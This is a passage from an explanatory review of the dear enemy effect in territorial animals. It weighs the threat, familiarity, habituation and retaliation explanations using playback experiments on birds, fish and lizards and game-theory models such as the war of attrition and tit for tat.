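| Average time before replying | 42.8 s | 33.2 s | 27.3 s |
| Average closest approach to the speaker | 15.0 m | 8.5 m | 9.8 m |
| Groups that usually stayed put before replying | 16 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

The groups replied about 15 seconds sooner to strangers than to neighbors in their usual place. They also tended to come closer, although that difference was not significant after Radford corrected for testing several measures at once. Once a group replied, its chorus was about as long and as fast in all three trials, and a similar share of the group joined in. So the evidence for a dear enemy effect comes from how quickly the birds reacted and whether they moved first, not from how they called. Radford knew which recording was playing in each trial, which is a bigger concern for distances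 estimated by eye than for reply times.

The difference fits the threat hypothesis, but as Radford acknowledges, familiarity could also explain much of it, since woodhoopoes hear their neighbors several times a day and strangers rarely. As with the alder flycatchers, the stronger response to neighbors calling from the opposite boundary suggests that the birds react to more than whether a sound is familiar, but they may have become used to hearing each chorus from a particular direction. They may also have good reason to worry about displaced neighbors, because the territories mostly lie in a line along rivers, and a neighboring group that calls from the far end has presumably crossed the owners' land or gone around it.

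A weakness in the threat explanation is that the permanent takeovers were seen in Kenya, while the playbacks were done in South Africa. Radford notes that nobody had confirmed such takeovers in the South African population. Christensen and Radford suggest that the effect might be reversed in Kenya, because territories there can have neighbors on several sides instead of one at each end. If they are right, the effect would be absent in the one population where strangers are known to take territories permanently. Their suggestion may still be correct, since more neighbors means more chances to lose something to one of them. But the hypothesis can easily fit opposite results when nobody has measured the losses in advance.

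### Can familiarity explain the changes?

Of these cases, the song sparrows and the late-season skylarks are the strongest evidence that familiarity isn't the only cause. In both, owners became less tolerant of their neighbors even though they had known them longer by then. Familiarity may still matter, since a male may be even calmer toward an unthreatening neighbor when he has learned from past encounters what that neighbor is like.

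Comparing two equally unfamiliar intruders is another way to separate the hypotheses. Quintana and Galdino (2017) confronted males of a small lizard, *Eurolophosaurus nanuzae*, with neighbors, strangers with tails and strangers that had lost their tails. Owners were more aggressive toward strangers than neighbors, and more aggressive toward strangers with tails than those without. A missing tail may be a sign of poor fighting ability, and in the formula a weaker intruder has a smaller chance *p* of taking the territory. The owners knew neither kind of stranger, so familiarity can't explain why they treated them differently, though it could still explain why they were less aggressive toward neighbors.

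Tumulty and Bee (2020) compared two closely related species of poison frog. Male golden rocket frogs defend bromeliads, plants they need for breeding, and they responded less aggressively to neighbors' calls than to strangers' calls. Male Kai rocket frogs don't defend anything they need for breeding, and they were equally aggressive to both. Temeles found a similar contrast between breeding and feeding territories, and the threat hypothesis would explain both contrasts in the same way. But golden rocket frogs also live closer together and keep their territories for longer, so they have more opportunity to get to know their neighbors and can avoid more fights by doing so. Tumulty and Bee think that what the frogs defend and how they live both matter, but comparing two species can't show how much each contributes.

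A stronger test would measure the losses directly. In song sparrows, researchers could use genetic tests to count how many chicks neighbors and strangers each sire, and could record how often each takes over a territory. They could then calculate the expected losses before playing any songs, and see whether males respond most strongly to the rivals that cause the largest losses. Without such figures, researchers can too easily decide after an experiment that the animals faced whatever threat would explain their behavior.

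What counts as evidence for the threat hypothesis depends on how researchers define threat. Zhao and colleagues say that most of the evidence favors the hypothesis, but they describe it as the idea that owners react more to strangers because strangers are unpredictable. Strangers are unpredictable partly because the owner has no experience of them, so some evidence for threat, on this definition, is also evidence for familiarity. The two hypotheses are easier to tell apart if threat means only what an intruder is likely to take, and familiarity means what the owner has learned about that intruder from earlier encounters.

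## Familiar rivals have less to learn by fighting

The familiarity hypothesis has more than one version because past encounters could reduce fighting in several ways. Ydenberg, Giraldeau and Falls argued in 1988 that neighbors have fewer long fights because they seldom misjudge which of them would win. Getty replied a year later that animals fight to learn about each other, and neighbors have little left to learn. Both arguments concern a model of conflict called the war of attrition. Owners may also simply get used to their neighbors.

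### The war of attrition

In this model, two rivals want the same thing, and whichever holds out longer gets it. Both display until one gives up. Displaying causes no injury, but it takes time and energy. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) asked how long an animal should hold out if the rivals are evenly matched and value the prize equally.

No fixed time limit works. If every animal gave up after ten minutes, one that stayed for eleven would always win. But if the usual limit rose until the time spent on a contest was worth more than half the prize, animals would lose on average by competing, and one that left immediately would do better. So how long an animal is willing to stay has to be unpredictable.

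Let V be the value of the prize and c the cost of each minute. Staying a little longer pays if the chance that the rival quits in that time, multiplied by V, is greater than the cost. If rivals quit more readily than that, it pays to outwait them, and if they quit less readily, it pays to leave at once. The balance is stable when every animal has the same constant chance of quitting:

chance of quitting per minute = c / V

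Staying times then follow an exponential distribution with a mean of V/c, so short stays are common and very long ones are rare. The chance that an animal is still willing to continue after t minutes is e^(−ct/V).

Suppose that winning a territory is worth 100 units and each minute of displaying uses up 5. Each animal has about a 5 percent chance per minute of quitting, so it is prepared to stay for 20 minutes on average. The contest ends when either animal quits, which takes 10 minutes on average, and by then each has used up 50 units. Each animal wins half the time, which is worth 50 units on average, so the contest uses up everything the two stood to gain. This is more plausible than it sounds, because the 100 units are only the advantage of winning over losing, and a bird that loses may still breed in a poorer place.

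The model also implies that an animal should give no sign that it is about to quit, since a rival that noticed would wait. Maynard Smith thought Siamese fighting fish fitted this quite well. Their contests vary greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behave alike until close to the end.

### Clear roles and mistaken ones

Rivals could avoid all this waste if they knew from the start which of them would give way. Maynard Smith showed that any difference both can see can settle the contest, even one that doesn't affect who would win a fight. Suppose the first to arrive always stays and the latecomer always leaves. An animal that arrives first half the time then gains an average of half the prize's value (V/2) per contest, instead of nothing. A latecomer that ignored the rule would face an owner prepared to hold out longer than the prize is worth.

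Real rivals usually differ in ways that do matter. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981), Parker and Rubenstein modeled contests in which one animal has more to gain and the two lose at different rates while fighting. Each should compare its own V/c, the value of winning divided by the rate of loss, with its rival's, and the one with the lower figure should retreat. If the territory is worth 100 to its owner, who loses 5 per minute of fighting, and 60 to an intruder, who loses 6, the figures are 20 and 10, so the intruder should leave immediately. Neither animal needs to know these numbers exactly, as long as both know whose is higher.

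A long contest starts when both animals believe they are the stronger one, which means the stronger animal is right and the weaker one is wrong. If each animal gets its role wrong with probability e, independently of the other, the chance of a long contest is e(1 − e). When animals are wrong 2 percent of the time, about 2 percent of their encounters turn into long contests, and when they are wrong 30 percent of the time, 21 percent do. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) had already reached the same general conclusion in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*: a visible difference will usually settle a contest without escalation, but rivals with imperfect information will sometimes escalate.

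Ydenberg, Giraldeau and Falls used this to explain the dear enemy effect. Neighbors have met often enough to know which of them will hold out longer in which places. An owner and a stranger each have to guess how strong the other is and how badly it wants the land. On this account, owners would fight strangers more than neighbors even if strangers were no more dangerous on average, because strangers are harder to judge.

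Even when the roles are clear, an animal may not accept the losing one. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that if winning contests is essential for breeding, natural selection will not favor animals that respect a rule under which they always lose. He called this the desperado effect. A floater that never gets to own a territory may be in that position. If so, owners and floaters could fight hard even though both know who is stronger, more because of what the floater needs than because of any mistake.

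### Fighting to learn

In the basic war of attrition, rivals learn nothing during a contest, so each animal might as well have decided in advance when to give up. In Getty's alternative, which Aires and colleagues call the "fighting to learn hypothesis," animals fight to gain information.

An example shows how quickly the lessons run out. Suppose the stronger of two rivals wins each bout 80 percent of the time, and at first neither has any idea which of them is stronger. After an animal has won n bouts in a row, the probability that it is the stronger one is

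0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ)

| Straight wins | Probability of being the stronger | Added by the latest bout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.04 |

A fight is worth having only if the result could change what the animal does next. The first fight with a stranger may decide whether the animal stays or leaves. But if it has already beaten a neighbor three times, a single defeat would only lower its confidence from 0.985 to 0.94, and it would presumably keep defending the boundary as before.

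Evenly matched rivals learn more slowly. If the stronger animal wins only 60 percent of bouts, three straight wins raise its confidence that it is stronger to 0.77, and it takes about ten straight wins to reach 0.98. *Chapter 11 Web Topics*, a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press, describes a more detailed version of this idea called the sequential assessment model. Each animal averages noisy impressions of how it compares with its opponent, and quits once it is sure enough that it is the weaker. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of impressions, so halving the error takes four times as many. Fights should therefore last longest between near equals.

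Maynard Smith and Parker also calculated how long an animal should keep fighting while it learns. They valued the prize at 10 and the harm from losing the first round at 1, with the harm doubling for each later loss. If the stronger animal wins 80 percent of rounds, the stable strategy is to quit after losing the third round. If it wins 95 percent, an animal should quit after losing the first, because that loss is already a reliable sign that it would lose the next. They assumed, for simplicity, that animals decide only from the latest round, so the exact numbers matter less than the trend toward quitting earlier when the stronger animal wins more reliably.

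### Habituation, and how to tell the three apart

Habituation, mentioned earlier as a possible reason for weak responses to neighbors, requires only a memory of a repeated stimulus, not a judgment about who would win. It concerns how an owner comes to fight its neighbors less, while the other two explanations concern why doing so benefits the owner. An owner might therefore avoid pointless fights by habituating to its neighbors. But if habituation is the whole explanation, some distinct predictions follow.

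| Situation | If mistakes about roles cause fights | If animals fight to learn | If owners only habituate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger that is obviously much weaker | Short contest | Short contest | Full response |
| A neighbor seen daily but never fought | Weak response only if watching shows who would win | Some fighting, to learn what watching can't show | Weak response |
| A rematch between a known winner and loser | Loser gives way quickly | Loser gives way quickly | Both respond less |
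| Old rivals of equal strength, with no other clue to who should win | Long contests continue | Contests get shorter | Contests get shorter |

*Opponent familiarity and contest experience jointly influence contest decisions in Kryptolebias marmoratus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2014) tested how mangrove killifish that had lost a fight behaved in a second one. Pairs of equal-sized fish fought until one won. The next day, half of the losers met the same winner again and the other half met a different winner of the same size. Across 240 second contests, losers were more likely to display or attack if they didn't know their opponent (p < 0.001). They also won more often against unfamiliar opponents, although they won only 25 contests in all.

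This is good evidence that the losers had learned something about a particular rival, because the unfamiliar opponents had also just won a fight and should have been about as formidable on average. Habituation is hard to reconcile with the result, since it should have calmed the winners too. But 221 of the 240 earlier winners attacked, and familiarity made no detectable difference to how often they attacked a loser after it had retreated. A beaten fish might still learn to fear one opponent without estimating its own chances of winning. The fish also fought in an experimental tank rather than across an established boundary, so the result shows what fish can learn from a fight but not how much that learning matters between neighbors.

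Other fish calm down without physically fighting. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, researchers put pairs of tanks side by side and removed the screen between them. Aggression largely fell over three days. It rose when the researchers swapped the pairs, then fell again by the third day. Fatigue alone doesn't explain the first decline, because the fish displayed again when they met a new neighbor. *Three-spined sticklebacks recognize familiar individuals by facial recognition* reports preliminary observations in which aggression toward a neighbor in the next tank also declined and leveled off within a week.

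This is what habituation predicts, and it counts against any version of Getty's idea in which animals must physically fight to learn. But fish can learn through glass how big a rival is and how long it keeps displaying. Skylarks are harder for both accounts of assessment to explain. Briefer and colleagues found that males responded weakly to distant neighbors they had probably never fought and hardly ever heard. The males could have habituated to the local dialect, but knowledge of a particular rival could not explain their weak response.

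Aires and colleagues cite an experiment on fiddler crabs as evidence that the dear enemy effect can disappear once a neighbor has lost its territory. The neighbor is as familiar as before, so habituation alone would not predict this. The threat hypothesis does, and *Non‐breeding social behaviour as an investment in reducing future territoriality costs* (Ramellini, Nyaguthii and colleagues, 2025) gives lower threat as the main reason for the effect generally. But the account based on role mistakes can also explain the result. A crab without a territory has much more to gain from winning (a higher V), so earlier contests no longer show which animal will hold out longer.

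### Damselfish in bottles

*Familiarity mediated by body size predicts intraspecific aggression in farming damselfishes* reports an experiment on both familiarity and body size, an obvious sign of fighting ability. These damselfish cultivate algae on coral reefs, in territories of about half a square meter. In June and July 2023, divers off Utila, Honduras, caught territory holders and put them in clear 3-liter bottles. After a recovery period, the divers placed a bottle in the middle of another fish's territory for three minutes and filmed the owner. Each of 17 owners faced one neighbor and one stranger, in random order. The strangers lived at least 5 meters away and were neighbors of other owners in the experiment.

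The researchers counted bites and rams. They also showed the first ten owners an empty bottle, and only one rammed it, once. The table gives the number of attacks their statistical model predicts for each kind of intruder.

| | Smaller than the owner | Larger than the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Stranger | 5.5 | 4.8 |

Owners attacked smaller fish more than larger ones, especially when those fish were neighbors. A small neighbor drew more than twice as many attacks as a large one, while a small stranger drew only about 13 percent more than a large stranger. But the estimates are very imprecise. The 90 percent interval is 2.6 to 14.8 for small neighbors and 1.0 to 6.9 for large ones, and only six owners faced a larger neighbor.

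The researchers also report strong evidence of a nasty neighbor effect, with owners more aggressive to neighbors overall, but their figures don't support such a firm conclusion. Their test gave a probability of 0.74 that owners treated neighbors and strangers the same, and they counted this as a difference because it was below 0.95. Taken at face value, that probability makes equal treatment nearly three times as likely as a difference. But the interval around their estimate of the difference excludes zero, so it seems fairest to treat the overall effect as unsettled. The researchers also write in their summary that owners attacked larger neighbors less than larger strangers, although their test showed no difference between the two.

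Habituation doesn't explain this result well, because it should reduce attacks on every neighbor regardless of size. The researchers favor an explanation that combines threat and fighting ability, in which neighbors are the bigger threat but owners hold back from those that could beat them. They also suggest that owners can predict more accurately what they would lose by fighting a neighbor, because they know more about it. That would explain why size made more difference among neighbors, and it is close to both the role-mistake account and Getty's.

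The bottle may explain the high number of attacks on small neighbors, which otherwise seems to contradict the idea that clear roles end a contest at once. A small fish that knew it would lose would normally swim away, but the bottled fish couldn't. The bottle also put the neighbor in the center of the owner's territory, where a neighbor doesn't belong. So the results support some kind of assessment over habituation, but they can't show how neighbors behave when the weaker one can leave.

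### Tilapia and their hormones

In Aires and colleagues' experiment on Mozambique tilapia, described earlier, neighbors had seen each other but had never touched before the four days of intrusions began. The resident was always the largest fish, so size should have made the roles fairly clear whether the intruder was a neighbor or a stranger. But residents still displayed at strangers more and attacked them more often, which suggests that mistakes about roles don't fully explain the difference.

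The jaw-locking contests, which were longer and more frequent with neighbors, fit Getty's idea surprisingly well. In a later version of the sequential assessment model, animals start with low-risk displays and move on to riskier behavior once the displays reveal little more. Oxford University Press gives the example of fish, which learn more about a rival from mouth wrestling than from displays. Neighboring tilapia had already been able to display through the partition for a week, so wrestling was the obvious way to learn more. On the first two days, residents also started these fights sooner with neighbors than with strangers.

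If residents were fighting to learn, the extra wrestling should have faded as they learned. The difference in how long they wrestled with neighbors and strangers was about half a standard deviation on the first day, slightly more on the second, and almost zero on the third. It rose to about a third of a standard deviation on the fourth day, though this could be due to chance. The boldness that Aires and colleagues suspect in familiar intruders could also explain the extra wrestling.

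The researchers also measured 11-ketotestosterone, the main hormone linked to male aggression in bony fish, in urine collected within five minutes of the tests on the first and last days. On the first day, levels were about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher after a stranger intruded than after a neighbor did (p = 0.053). By the fourth day, levels had fallen overall (p < 0.001), and the difference between the two kinds of intrusion was no longer statistically detectable (p = 0.30).

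Aires and colleagues interpret the fall in the hormone as habituation. If so, the fish were probably getting used to intrusions in general, because the stranger was a different fish every day and there was no sign that the hormone fell more for the neighbor than for strangers. Even as the hormone fell over the four days, residents started displaying and attacking sooner, and displayed more often. Habituation therefore can't explain why they treated neighbors differently.

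Aires and colleagues think residents came to see the neighbor as a greater threat because it kept turning up on their side of the tank. That favors the threat hypothesis over familiarity alone, since the neighbor was becoming more familiar throughout. But the residents may also have been punishing the neighbor for crossing the boundary, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

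## Restraint kept up by retaliation

An owner that punishes trespassing gives its neighbor a reason to stay in its own territory. If both neighbors do this, each may leave the other alone even though either could gain by intruding. On this view, the dear enemy effect is a truce that lasts because each neighbor retaliates if the other breaks it.

### The dilemma between neighbors

Biologists usually describe the truce with the prisoner's dilemma, a game from economics and the social sciences that Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton adapted to evolution in 1981. In each encounter, an owner either holds back or intrudes, and so does its neighbor. These are the usual illustrative payoffs to the owner:

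| | Neighbor holds back | Neighbor intrudes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner holds back | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Owner intrudes | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The owner gets more by intruding whether the neighbor stays out (5 instead of 3) or intrudes (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the neighbor, so in a single encounter both intrude and get 1 each, though each would have gotten 3 if both had stayed out.

It is uncertain whether real territories work like this. Godard (1993), in *Tit for tat among neighboring hooded warblers*, argues that most of the ranking is plausible. Two males that respect a boundary save time and energy, and a male that holds back while his neighbor intrudes could lose his mate or his land. But T may not be greater than R, and nobody had measured this in any territorial animal. The few hooded warblers Godard had seen with two mates typically had very large territories, so a male might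 gain a mate by taking land. But the boundary may already lie where more land would take more effort to defend than it is worth. If so, neither neighbor is tempted to cross it, and both would respect it even without the threat of retaliation.

### How likely the next encounter has to be

Retaliation can only deter a neighbor that expects to meet its rival again. Let w be the continuation probability, the chance that the two will meet again after any given encounter. The expected number of further encounters is w/(1 − w).

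Suppose first that an owner retaliates permanently, so that a single intrusion ends the truce for good. A neighbor that intrudes gains T − R = 2 now and loses R − P = 2 in every later encounter. Holding back is at least as good if

T − R ≤ (R − P) × w/(1 − w)

which rearranges to

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5

*Tit for tat* is a milder rule. The owner holds back in the first encounter and from then on copies whatever the neighbor did last time. This gives the neighbor a new option, which is to intrude once, put up with one retaliation, and then go back to the truce. It gains 2 now and, if there is a next encounter, loses R − S = 3 in it. Tit for tat therefore also needs

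w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3

The table shows what a neighbor can expect to earn in total.

| Continuation probability | Always hold back | Always intrude, against either rule | Intrude once, then hold back, against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 14.6 |

At 0.4, neither rule keeps the neighbor at home. At 0.6, permanent retaliation does, but under tit for tat the neighbor still gains slightly from a single intrusion. At 0.8, both rules work.

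For territorial animals, w depends on whether both neighbors survive and stay put. If each has the same independent chance of doing so, w is that chance squared, so each needs about a 71 percent chance for w to reach 0.5 and an 82 percent chance for it to reach 2/3. Weatherhead's *Effects of female reproductive success of familiarity and experience* reports that, on average, 55 percent of territorial male red-winged blackbirds in Ontario returned from one year to the next, and 81 percent of those took up their former territories. That gives one male a 45 percent chance of being back in the same place, and two neighbors about a 20 percent chance of both being back, if their fates are independent. This is well below both 0.5 and 2/3, so a blackbird that could only retaliate the following spring would not deter its neighbors.

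But blackbirds can retaliate the same day. If two neighbors meet daily and have an 80 percent chance of both lasting through a 60-day season, the chance that they meet again the next day is about 99.6 percent. Quick retaliation can therefore support a truce even between animals that probably won't share a second season.

The truce should weaken as the season ends, because the neighbors may not meet again for months, if at all. If both sides know which encounter will be their last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. They then have no reason to hold back in the encounter before it either, and so on back to the first. The skylarks that stopped tolerating their neighbors late in the season fit this prediction, although crowding could also explain their behavior.

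An owner also has to notice intrusions to retaliate. If it notices only a fraction d of them, tit for tat needs w × d to be at least 2/3, which is impossible when d is one half. This matters because male birds take much of what they can from their neighbors in secret. In *The Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Populations*, Olendorf (2001) found that 36 percent of 252 nestlings in a Michigan population of red-winged blackbirds came from extra-pair matings, yet the males stayed fairly peaceful. Olendorf suggests that the truce may be valuable enough for them to tolerate some cheating. Another possibility is that the truce covers land but not matings.

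### Experiments with simulated intrusions

To test for retaliation, researchers make a neighbor appear to break the truce and see whether the owner treats that neighbor differently afterward.

Godard did this with 12 male hooded warblers in a North Carolina forest in 1990, and analyzed the results for ten. Godard first played each male three minutes of a neighbor's song from about 10 meters inside their shared boundary. Godard then moved the loudspeaker at least 50 meters into the male's territory and played either the same neighbor's song or a stranger's, from two places in turn, until the male came close. At least 45 minutes later, Godard played the neighbor's song from near the boundary again. Eight to ten days after that, Godard ran the other version of the test on each male, using a different neighbor's song.

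After a neighbor appeared to intrude, males responded more strongly to that neighbor near the boundary on all seven measures. After a stranger appeared to intrude, their response to the neighbor rose on only three measures, and by less. The two treatments also differed in a combined score, by an amount very unlikely to arise by chance (P < 0.001).

So the males weren't simply agitated by an intrusion. Habituation doesn't explain the result either, because by the final playback they had already heard the offending neighbor three times and should have been responding less. However, Godard didn't play a neighbor's song equally often from the neighbor's own side of the boundary, so hearing so much of one male might in itself have put the owner on guard. Akçay, Reed and colleagues (2010), in *Indirect reciprocity*, answer a similar objection to their own work on song sparrows. Males often sing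 a great deal from inside their territories, and if that alone provoked their neighbors, there would be no dear enemy effect to explain.

Hooded warblers migrate, but Hyman (2002) ran a similar test on Carolina wrens, which stay all year, in *Conditional strategies in territorial defense*. By 2009, according to *Good neighbour, bad neighbour*, researchers had found conditional retaliation in migratory species but not in species that keep the same neighbors for a long time. This may be because long-term neighbors are more forgiving.

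The same study tested this idea on song sparrows that also live beside the same neighbors all year. The researchers simulated an intrusion by one neighbor, then played his song and the song of a neighbor that had not intruded, each from the boundary shared with that neighbor. Males responded more strongly to the intruder's song, by 1.28 standard deviations, a large difference. Living beside the same neighbors year-round therefore doesn't rule out retaliation.

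Playbacks alone can't show whether an owner changes how it treats the actual neighbor. Olendorf, Getty and colleagues (2004) studied red-winged blackbirds in *Male red-winged blackbirds distrust unreliable and sexually attractive neighbours*. The details here come from an earlier version of the work in Olendorf's thesis. The birds nested around small experimental ponds, and the researchers kept the real neighbor in a covered cage indoors during the playbacks so he couldn't interfere. Six males heard that neighbor's song from about 10 meters inside their territories, and six heard a stranger's. Forty-five minutes later, the first group responded much more aggressively to the neighbor's song from the boundary.

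The researchers then released the neighbor and watched each pair for 20 minutes the next day. Both groups of owners were more aggressive toward their neighbors than before the experiment, but the increase was greater in males that had heard the simulated intrusion. With six males in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result shows that the change can last overnight and affect how an owner treats his actual neighbor, even though the neighbor was caged during the simulated intrusion.

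Mammals may do something similar with scent. Christensen and Radford cite a 2014 study in which Monclús and colleagues placed droppings in the territories of European rabbits in five colonies in central Spain. The rabbits marked more over strangers' droppings than over neighbors', which they treated much like an odorless control. Christensen and Radford report that when the researchers kept putting down a neighbor's droppings, the rabbits responded more and more strongly, whereas habituation would have weakened their responses. But marking over a scent on one's own land is mild retaliation, and the neighbor might not find out about it.

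### Retaliation or a revised estimate of threat?

These results also fit the threat hypothesis. A neighbor that has just intruded is more likely to intrude again, which raises the chance *p* that the owner will lose something to it, so the owner should defend harder. An owner could respond this way without trying to change the neighbor's behavior.

Godard acknowledges this. Under the role-mistake account of Ydenberg and colleagues, an owner that hears a neighbor deep inside its territory concludes that the neighbor now has more to gain from a fight, and prepares for a harder contest. *Good neighbour, bad neighbour* suggests instead that an intrusion mainly raises the owner's estimate of the risk that this neighbor will mate with his partner, and that he becomes more aggressive to prevent it.

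Other findings favor this reading. Olendorf observed that male blackbirds were more aggressive toward neighbors that had sired young on their territories, but also toward neighbors that had sired more extra-pair young across the population. Females often mate away from the territory, so a male probably can't tell which neighbors sired young there. Olendorf thinks males judge how attractive a neighbor is to females and are more aggressive toward the attractive ones. If so, they are responding to the risk that a neighbor will sire young on their territory, whether or not he already has.

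Song sparrows also act more aggressively toward a neighbor that has intruded on another bird's territory. Akçay and colleagues fitted ten males with radio transmitters and, within earshot of each tagged male, played one neighbor's song (the intruder) from inside another neighbor's territory (the victim). Half an hour later they began playing the songs of the intruder and the victim, 15 minutes apart, each from that bird's own boundary. Eight of the ten males approached the intruder's song and three approached the victim's. On average, they came within about 20 meters of the intruder's speaker and 30 meters of the victim's. The effect was about as large as when the intrusion was on the male's own territory (1.20 standard deviations, compared with 1.28).

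Akçay and colleagues call this indirect reciprocity, in which animals cooperate or not depending on how a partner has treated others. The threat hypothesis predicts it, since a bird that has just invaded the territory next door may well invade the listener's next. Simple tit for tat doesn't predict it, because the intruder has done nothing to the listener.

Godard points out that the two explanations are compatible. An owner may respond only to danger and still make trespassing not worthwhile for the neighbor. The conditions on w concern what the neighbor can expect, so they are the same whether the owner attacks as a policy or out of alarm. The dispute is over why natural selection favors owners that respond this way. If the immediate benefits of extra defense outweigh the effort and risk, its effect on the neighbor's later behavior is an additional benefit, and reciprocity isn't needed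 to explain the defense.

The prisoner's dilemma makes this hard to settle, because retaliation in the game requires no immediate sacrifice. An owner gets 1 instead of 0 if it intrudes on a neighbor that is still intruding. Akçay and colleagues likewise say that aggression toward an aggressive neighbor is in the owner's immediate interest. The sacrifice comes earlier, when each neighbor passes up the 5 (T) it could have had by breaking the truce, which is why it matters so much that nobody has measured T.

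Clearer evidence would come from retaliation that is a bad bargain in the short run. Let k be what the extra aggression costs the owner, b what it protects right away, and f what the owner gains because the neighbor behaves better later. An owner that only updates its estimate of threat should retaliate when b is greater than k. Reciprocity is needed to explain retaliation when

b < k < b + f

If an animal loses 4 units by attacking a neighbor, saves 1 immediately and gains 6 later because the attack makes the neighbor show restraint, the attack is worthwhile only because of its effect on the neighbor.

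None of the playback experiments measured these quantities, and they could not have measured f, because a loudspeaker can't learn to intrude less. Researchers would need to study real neighbors that intrude, and record whether those that meet retaliation intrude less afterward. They should also record what the owner does and when. A male worried about paternity should stay close to his mate. If he instead leaves her unguarded to attack a neighbor that has already gone home, he is taking a risk now for a later benefit. Retaliation meant to protect paternity should also fade once the female has finished laying, because a neighbor can no longer father any of that brood, although the owner could still be defending land.

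A second blackbird experiment comes closer to such a test. *Cooperative nest defence in red-winged blackbirds*, by Olendorf, Getty and Scribner, studied how neighbors help drive off predators. The thesis again describes an earlier version. The researchers placed a stuffed crow on the boundary between two males' territories. For six pairs, they caged one male out of sight and played his song from his own territory, so that he seemed to be at home and refusing to help. His neighbor defended less against the crow, and still defended less the next day, when the caged male was back and helping normally. In six control pairs, defense increased over the same period.

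Holding back from a crow near one's own nests could put them at risk, and Olendorf argues that danger can't explain the second day, when the male had help again. But the male may have expected to be left alone with the crow once more. In that case, he was still acting on a revised estimate, this time of his neighbor's reliability. The statistical evidence for an overall difference between the groups is also only moderately strong (P < 0.05). The thesis gives the same test value, 6.084, for the second-day result and for a comparison in the intrusion experiment, so one of them may be a copying error.

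### Feuds and forgiveness

If neighbors retaliate permanently, one mistake ends the truce. A male may chase an insect over the boundary, or mistake a stranger's song for his neighbor's. If each neighbor strays by accident in 1 percent of encounters, the truce has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 50 encounters (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Under tit for tat, the mistake starts a feud in which the second owner retaliates in the next encounter, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns. Each then averages 2.5 per encounter instead of 3. After another accidental intrusion, both may intrude every time and get 1 each. If the neighbor is also playing tit for tat and w is above 2/3, the injured owner does better to ignore the original mistake. Tit for tat deters deliberate intrusions under the same condition, so retaliating for an accident is most wasteful in the relationships that retaliation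 protects best.

An owner can limit the damage by overlooking some intrusions at random. If it ignores a fraction g of them, a deliberate intruder faces a smaller expected loss, and deterrence requires

(1 − g) × w × (R − S) ≥ T − R

With the payoffs above and w = 0.9, g can be as high as about 0.26, so an owner can forgive about one intrusion in four without making trespassing worthwhile for the neighbor. If both neighbors do this, a feud ends after about three retaliations on average, or sooner, when it might otherwise have lasted until one of them died. An owner that forgave half of all intrusions would encourage more of them.

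There is less evidence on forgiveness than on retaliation. Godard did not test for it, but noticed no extra hostility between neighboring warblers in the days after the playbacks. Olendorf's blackbirds were still aggressive a day later, and Olendorf suggests that a pair may have to rebuild its truce gradually after it is broken. It is hard to say how long the aggression would have to last to count as evidence against tit for tat, because the rule is defined in rounds and the birds' interactions have no clear rounds.

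Sogawa and Kohda (2018), in *Tit for Tat in the Dear Enemy Relationship Between Territorial Females*, tested forgiveness in a small African cichlid. Eight females each spent four days beside a neighbor in an adjoining tank. The researchers then put the neighbor in a clear case in the middle of the female's tank for five minutes before returning it to its own tank. The females attacked the neighbor while it was in their tank and stopped almost as soon as it was back in its own. In a separate test, six females kept attacking a stranger after the researchers moved it from the case to the neighboring tank.

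Sogawa and Kohda take this as support for tit for tat with immediate forgiveness. But tit for tat calls for retaliation in the next encounter, and these fish fought only during the intrusion itself, which is ordinary defense. More telling, the females spent much longer near the boundary after their neighbor had intruded, but not after a stranger had. They seem to have stopped fighting the neighbor without trusting it again, which again looks as if they had revised their estimate of the threat.

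Eavesdropping could make feuds spread. A song sparrow that hears one neighbor attack another may not know that the attacker was retaliating. If the listener treats the attacker as an aggressor and attacks him, a third bird may make the same mistake about the listener. Akçay and colleagues warn that this chain reaction could undo the truce across a neighborhood. They think territorial birds can avoid it because each has only a few neighbors to keep track of. The males in their study had three to five.

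## What a stable neighbor is worth

Retaliation gives an owner a reason not to provoke its neighbor. An owner may also do better if its neighbor survives and stays put. When a neighbor dies or loses its territory, another animal usually moves in, and the owner then has to fight over the boundary again, perhaps with a stronger rival. Driving out a settled neighbor would have the same result, so an owner may benefit from restraint even if the neighbor would never retaliate.

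If a settled neighbor is valuable enough, owners should sometimes go beyond restraint and fight on its behalf.

### When helping a neighbor pays

Getty argued in 1987 that territorial neighbors may form defensive coalitions, in which one owner helps another drive off an intruder. Helping is costly, but it can cost less than settling a boundary with a successful intruder. Let *s* be the amount by which help raises the neighbor's chance of keeping its territory. Let *N* be the extra cost to the helper of living beside the intruder instead, and *c* the cost of helping, including the risk of leaving its own land unguarded. Helping pays when

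s × N > c

Suppose a neighbor has a 40 percent chance of beating an intruder alone and a 90 percent chance with help, and that a new neighbor would mean 10 units of extra fighting for the helper (*N* = 10). Help is then worth (0.9 − 0.4) × 10 = 5 units. If the neighbor would win 85 percent of the time alone, help that raises its chance to 90 percent is worth only 0.5 units. *N* can be negative if the intruder would make a better neighbor than the present one.

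An animal can benefit from defending a threatened neighbor even if the neighbor never returns the favor. But when the threatened animal has several neighbors, each may gain from its survival and would do best if another took the risk of defending it.

Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2009), in *Neighbor intervention*, modeled this idea as a game between a challenger, the owner it attacks and a neighbor that might help the owner. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no alternative can outdo once the whole population uses it. In a simplified version where all animals are equally strong, helping is part of such a strategy only if fighting is a small burden compared with renegotiating a boundary.

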